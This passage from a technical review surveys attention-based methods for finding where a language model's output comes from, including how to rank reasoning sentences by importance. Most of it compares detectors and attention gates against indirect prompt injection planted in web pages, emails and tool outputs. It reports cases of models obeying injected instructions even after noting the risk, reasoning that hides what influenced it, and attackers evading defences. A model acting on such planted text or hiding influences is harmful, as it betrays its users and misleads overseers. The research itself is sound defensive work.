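In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) examined why such detectors transfer badly. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so one can compare their lookback ratios head by head on the same text. On one ungrounded token, the correlation was 0.04, near zero like the correlations between retrieval scores in different model families. A classifier trained to use head 13 in layer 30 of one model will therefore be using an unrelated head in the other.

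LEMON treats the heads in a layer as an unordered set and combines their attention weights with the probability of each token. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, leaving out each of the six in turn. The table shows the average AUROC on RAGTruth.

| Detector | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, heads paired by number | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios, after matching similar heads | 0.571 |
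| Token probabilities alone, no training | 0.598 |
| LEMON without attention weights | 0.645 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Attention adds about 0.05 to what the same network achieves with token probabilities. Running the detector on the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, increased the time per token by 6% to 8%, so the modest gain requires little extra time.

Another LEMON result casts doubt on whether the detector measures reliance on a document. Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran it on questions that models answered without a document, and its AUROC was 0.677, nearly the same as before. The detector may be picking up signs of model uncertainty, which often accompanies ungrounded text. Those signs can help flag ungrounded answers, but they can't show which passage an answer came from.

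### Which steps of written reasoning matter

A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, and this text becomes context for everything that follows. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that steer the rest. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and 10 mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and these 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

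The first measure is resampling. The model generates 100 continuations from just before a sentence, writing a replacement for it each time, and 100 from just after it. The sentence is important if the two sets of final answers differ. Many replacements just reword the sentence and so can't show whether it mattered, so the comparison uses only those with a different meaning.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20 bits, from five digits of four bits each. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal first, which leads to the right answer, 19. The total is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Sentence 13 was the most important sentence in this solution, as measured by resampling. Bogdan and colleagues list five alternatives that the model wrote in its place, three of which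 led to wrong answers.

A simpler test stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer. This misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model has to answer before it can use the plan. Across all the solutions, the test ranks calculations as most important, while resampling gives more weight to plans and expressions of doubt. This is probably because the plan often determines the calculation, so the model would write it anyway, even though the answer may need it.

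The second measure uses attention. Some heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, keep attending to the same few earlier sentences from one sentence to the next. The same heads tended to stand out in both halves of the problem set (r = 0.67), and the 16 most concentrated heads mostly attended to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. Randomly chosen heads also had a correlation of 0.45, so much of that overlap isn't specific to receiver heads.

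Removing receiver heads lowers the model's accuracy only slightly more than removing other heads. On a separate set of 32 problems, its accuracy was 64.1%. Removing 512 of its 1,920 heads lowered this to 27.7% when they were receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they were mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads removed, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, respectively, and removing 128 made no significant difference. Written mathematics seemed more sensitive to the loss of retrieval heads, although that experiment used a different model and different problems.

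The third measure, attention suppression, keeps the written solution unchanged but blocks attention to one sentence in every head and layer. It records how much the predictions at each later sentence change. In the base-16 problem, it linked the first doubt about leading zeros, in sentence 12, to the explanation in sentence 66.

The average rank correlations between the three measures are low. If the measures agreed on which sentences were important, an overseer could use attention, which takes little compute to measure, as a guide to what to read.

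| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

The correlation of 0.22 was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But its square is about 0.05, so the ranking by attention accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranking by resampling. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, then of any two sentences, the one with more attention is more important about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

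Attention may not be solely at fault, since the two measures based on interventions agree no better with each other. These two measure different things. Suppose sentence 32 gives a result and sentence 33 repeats it. Blocking attention to sentence 32 has little effect, because the model can still read the result from sentence 33 when it writes later sentences. Resampling from sentence 32 also rewrites sentence 33, so the effect can be large. Resampling is also noisy, especially when few of the replacements differ in meaning from the original.

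Bogdan and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. Blocking a whole sentence gives the model an input unlike those in training, and a sentence's place in the solution affects how much attention it can get. They still consider the agreement substantial, given how much the measures differ. The agreement supports the claim that plans and doubts tend to matter, but it is too weak to identify the decisive sentence in a particular solution.

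### What written reasoning leaves out

All three measures rank sentences that the model wrote, so they can't detect an influence the model never mentioned. Bogdan and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably match its internal reasoning, citing *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) among other papers. In their 2026 experiments, Jia and Mu found the opposite gap, in which the model writes a step that hardly affects its answer.

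An attribution method can find an unmentioned influence only if the prompt is among its sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply AT2 to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with sources that include both the model's reasoning and any document in the prompt. AT2 again predicted the effects of removing sources about as well as a method that removes sources repeatedly for each example.

A method that keeps the model's written reasoning fixed can miss the influence of earlier text. Suppose a prompt includes a remark that a professor favours option C, and the model then argues for C without mentioning the professor. If someone removes the remark but keeps the argument, the model will still answer C, because the argument leads to that answer. The remark gets a score near zero, even though it may be why the model argued for C. Measuring its full effect requires removing the remark and having the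 model reason again from the start, many times, because the reasoning varies from run to run.

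## Detecting when a model follows untrusted text

An influence that a model doesn't mention is more dangerous when an outsider has planted it. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions into text that a model will process as data, hoping the model will follow them. The attack is direct if the attacker writes to the model, and indirect if an agent picks up the text from a web page, email or document while working for someone else. The hidden instruction on the hotel's web page is an indirect injection.

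### Commands and data in one sequence

An agent's software joins the system prompt, the user's request and any tool outputs into one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but the same layers process everything. As Gupta and Tembey note, this leaves no hard boundary between instructions and data. In a standard transformer, only the causal mask limits which tokens a head can attend to, so a head at the end of the sequence can attend to a web page returned by a tool as easily as to the user's request. Developers train models to give the user priority over web pages, but nothing in the architecture enforces this.

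Deleting the page and running the agent again would show whether the page caused the email, but the agent needs the page to compare hotels. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe a 2025 defence called MELON that hides the user's request instead. If the agent makes the same tool call without the request, something else probably prompted the call. This test doubles the computation for every step. A detector that uses attention weights needs only the agent's normal run, but it has to infer from those weights whether the model is about to follow the untrusted text.

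### How Attention Tracker scores a prompt

The best-known detector of this kind comes from *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024), which measured attention from the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, some heads attended much less to the original instruction when the data contained an injection. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect, and it was stronger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

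To find these heads in a new model, the method uses 30 random sentences written by GPT-4. The model reads each sentence once as it is and once with a simple injection added. A head qualifies if

(mean − 4 × standard deviation) without injection > (mean + 4 × standard deviation) with injection

where both means refer to the head's total weight on the trusted instruction. The table shows three invented heads, with standard deviations in brackets.

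| Head | Mean without injection | Mean with injection | Left side | Right side | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (0.03) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.48 | 0.36 | Yes |
| B | 0.60 (0.07) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.32 | 0.36 | No |
| C | 0.30 (0.02) | 0.60 (0.02) | 0.22 | 0.68 | No |

Head B has the same means as head A but varies too much. Head C changes reliably, but its weight on the instruction rises during an attack, and the rule excludes all such heads.

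For a new prompt, the method averages the selected heads' weight on the instruction. It flags the prompt if this average, the focus score, falls below a threshold. Kawasaki and Lee point out that the published code uses a ratio instead:

focus = weight on instruction / (weight on instruction + weight on data)

The ratio excludes the weight on attention sinks, so a head that puts 0.90 of its weight on a sink, 0.06 on the instruction and 0.04 on the data has a focus of 0.6.

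Hung and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on two collections of short prompts and report an AUROC up to 10% higher than that of earlier detectors. They measured how well the method detects that an injection is present, not whether the model obeys it.

### Five signals compared

Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, separated the two questions. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Every prompt had a trusted task followed by external content, both clearly labelled. Another 1,000 prompts in the same format contained no attack.

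An attack counted as successful only if the model's response materially did what the attacker wanted. Quoting the injection, warning about it or refusing it didn't count. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, judged each response twice, and unclear cases went to a further review. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

Gupta and Tembey then compared five detectors, all built without information about which attacks succeeded. Each AUROC in the table measures how well a detector separates one group of attacks from the benign prompts.

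| Detector | What its score measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | How far selected heads attend to the external content instead of the task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the vector just before the answer resembles those of agents that have just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
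| Role probe | How much the external content resembles a system prompt inside the model | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | Whether the vector at the last prompt token resembles those of injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | Whether internal vectors point to words such as "injection" or "fraud" | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

On both models, the first three detectors separated successful attacks better than unsuccessful ones, and the last two did the reverse. With all attacks pooled, Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, third and fourth of the five detectors respectively. The pooled figure is an average weighted by the number of attacks in each group, so it depends on how often attacks succeed. Attention Tracker's pooled AUROC would be even lower on a model where nearly all attacks failed, although it might still detect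 the few that succeeded.

### Obeying and recognising

To follow an injected instruction, a model has to carry information from it to the position where the answer begins. Attention Tracker measures some of this transfer, which may be why its scores are higher when the model follows the instruction.

PIShield instead trains a probe to distinguish injected prompts from clean ones, regardless of whether the model follows the injection. A blatant injection is easy to recognise, and recognising it may help the model reject it. The probe would then give its highest scores to attacks that fail. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2025) traced some refusal behaviour to a small set of heads.

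However, a model that recognizes an injection doesn't always refuse to follow it. Gupta and Tembey cite the study that introduced the exposure probe. That study examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action.

The comparison can't prove that attention to the injection caused the model to obey, because the successful and unsuccessful attacks were different texts. They may have differed in wording, length or source, any of which could affect both attention and obedience. Gupta and Tembey also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, all made by the same recipe. The strengthened versions account for 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so the detectors may have responded partly to the recipe. On Qwen they account for only 7%, too few to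 explain the gap between 0.949 and 0.691.

Earlier layers mix information from preceding tokens into each token's representation, so a head that attends to the external content may also retrieve information about the user's request, which came earlier in the prompt.

Both AUROC figures for each model compare attacks with benign text, so neither directly measures how well a detector separates obeyed attacks from resisted ones. Attention Tracker's average score on Qwen was 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for unsuccessful ones, which suggests a real difference. A causal test would keep a successful attack unchanged, stop the selected heads from attending to it, and check whether the model still obeyed.

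### Long tool outputs

A real agent may read pages of bank records or chat messages in which an injection takes up only a line or two. In work sponsored by the security company HiddenLayer, Kawasaki and Lee tested whether Attention Tracker still works in this setting. They used the same five models as Hung and colleagues, but first corrected an error in the published code. The error had misplaced the boundary between instruction and data for some models.

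They also built AttnDA, which uses the same ratios but learns a weight for every head:

weight of a head = (mean focus under attack − mean focus without attack) / (sum of the two variances)

A small added constant keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero. A head whose focus rises during an attack gets a positive weight, so AttnDA can use heads like C. The table shows the average AUROC across the five models. "Synthetic" means Kawasaki and Lee chose or weighted the heads using random sentences like those in the original method. "Same source" means they used other examples from the same dataset as the test.

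| Test | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same source | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short single prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Emails to an assistant (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Tool outputs (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Banking and Slack agents (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker performed close to chance even when Kawasaki and Lee selected its heads using AgentDojo examples. AttnDA scored 0.94 when trained on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on any of the other datasets.

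The heads useful for detecting attacks seem to differ between AgentDojo and other data. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads put a larger share of their attention on the user's request during AgentDojo attacks, and Attention Tracker's rule excludes all of them. The head weights learned from AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those learned from other data, compared with an average of 0.80 between two sets learned from different random samples of the AgentDojo examples.

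A threshold set on short prompts doesn't carry over to AgentDojo. In Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of clean and attacked AgentDojo prompts largely overlapped, so no threshold would separate them well. Length is a likely reason, because a tool output with thousands of tokens can draw attention away from a one-line request even when it contains no injection. The lookback ratio similarly changes as an answer gets longer.

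These results conflict less with Gupta and Tembey's than they appear to. Kawasaki and Lee didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones. If most of the AgentDojo attacks failed, Gupta and Tembey's results would also predict a low AUROC, although 0.57 is lower than either of their figures for failed attacks. The models also differ in size and age, and the AgentDojo test had only 51 examples.

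### Harmless instructions and failed attacks

Many instructions in tool outputs are legitimate. A grammar checker may return "use active voice" to an agent helping someone edit an essay, and a detector that flags every instruction would block it. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a classifier with three categories: text with an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, text with an instruction that fits it, and text without instructions.

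AlignSentinel uses the attention from each token of the incoming text to each token of the trusted instruction, in every head and layer. A small network processes each pair of tokens separately, and the classifier uses the average of its outputs. Averaging the attention weights before this step took less computation but was usually less accurate.

On a benchmark covering eight kinds of application, the classifier's error rates were at most a few per cent. Attention Tracker missed 49% to 95% of the direct injections, depending on the application, and raised false alarms on no more than 2% of the other prompts. This imbalance suggests that its threshold was badly set for these prompts, though its scores may also have separated injections from other prompts poorly.

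GPT-4o wrote the AlignSentinel benchmark, so the classifier may have partly learned how GPT-4o phrases each category. On a separate benchmark, AlignSentinel made almost no errors on tool outputs but missed 4% to 10% of conflicting instructions from users. Its categories describe the text and don't indicate whether a model will obey it.

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly predicts whether a model follows an injection. It calculates each head's share of attention on the instruction and trains two classifiers on these shares. The first predicts whether an injection is present. The second, trained only on attacks, predicts whether the model followed the injection. BASIS blocks a prompt only if both give a high score.

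Across six models and four tasks, the presence classifier had an AUROC of 1.000. When Qin and colleagues used its score to predict which attacks would succeed, its AUROC was 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the obedience classifier. In Qwen3-8B, about 10 heads were enough to detect presence, while the obedience classifier typically used 100 to 300. If obedience depends on so many heads, a short list of heads like Attention Tracker's will miss part of the signal.

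One test ran 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B as it judged the sentiment of texts, using the baseline version of the instruction. The model resisted 322, and the other 178 succeeded. BASIS blocked all but 8 of the 178 successful attacks, along with about 40 of the 322 that the model resisted. Attention Tracker blocked all 500, including the 322 that the model would have resisted.

In these tests, attention moved away from the instruction whether or not the model obeyed the injection, and Attention Tracker detected injections perfectly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Attention Tracker mainly detects whether the model obeys. The attacks in this study may have been more uniform and easier to detect than Gupta and Tembey's, but no study has run both sets of attacks on the same models.

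The obedience classifier is also weaker against an attacker who can see its scores. In the worst case Qin and colleagues tested, it caught 73% of successful attacks, down from 94%.

### How often an alarm is real

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if injections are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of injected documents and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and one document in 1,000 contains an injection. The table shows the results for 100,000 documents.

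| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms are real, about 1.6%. If one document in ten contained an injection, 64% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

A high AUROC doesn't prevent this. If the scores of clean and injected documents follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with these error rates has an AUROC of about 0.96, slightly above Attention Tracker's best result in Gupta and Tembey's comparison. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08%. The 1,000 benign prompts in that comparison are too few to measure a rate that low, since 0.08% of them is less than one prompt.

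False alarms matter less if each one takes little work to check. An operator could run a slower test, such as repeating the step without the user's request, only on flagged documents. That would add a second run for about 5% of documents instead of all of them, but it would not catch the 20 injections that the detector missed.

### Restricting what heads read

Instead of raising alarms, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, limit how much each head can read from untrusted text. The agent's software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the prompt's fixed formatting. Each head then gets a gate g, a number between 0 and 1, for every combination of the reading token's label and the label of the token it reads:

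new score = old score + log g

As in DySCO, this scales the token's relative weight, here by a factor of g. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to untrusted text and 0.4 to the user's request. With a gate of 0.1 on the untrusted text and 1 on the request, the untrusted share falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.4), or 13%.

Training adjusts only the gates, 46,080 numbers in Llama-3.3-70B, to favour answers that follow the user over those that follow an injection. The next table compares this model with and without gates on two agent benchmarks.

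| Benchmark | Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Original | 53.7% | 36.2% | 23.1% |
| AgentDojo | With gates | 58.5% | 52.4% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | Original | 33.7% | 30.9% | 18.5% |
| AgentDyn | With gates | 18.3% | 18.4% | 1.4% |

The gates stopped most attacks on both benchmarks, but on AgentDyn the model completed far fewer tasks. Gupta and Tembey note that AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from outside sources, and the gates may have kept the model from following those too.

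Shilov and colleagues also trained other models to write attacks. The most effective of these attackers succeeded 99% of the time against the original Llama model and 1% of the time against the version with gates. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the rates were 97% and 10%. Attackers with full access to the gated GPT-OSS-20B could still reach a 50% success rate, but they needed about three times as much computation as without gates.

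Shilov and colleagues changed the model's attention and its behaviour changed, which is better evidence that attention contributes to obedience than any of the detectors provide. But they trained gates on every head together, so the result doesn't show whether the few heads that Attention Tracker selects matter.

Most gates reduced attention to untrusted text, but a minority increased it. To find out what the minority does, Shilov and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and report any injected instructions. The original model reported 11% of them. It reported 28% with only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, 4% with only those that reduce it, and 3% with all the gates on. The full protection therefore makes the model less likely to warn the user. A model may need to attend closely to an injection in order to report it, so heavy attention to untrusted text isn't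 always a bad sign.

The gates depend on the agent's software to supply correct labels. They don't suit tasks in which the agent should follow outside instructions, such as the steps for installing a program. They also can't restrict what the attention-free layers of a hybrid model carry forward from untrusted text.
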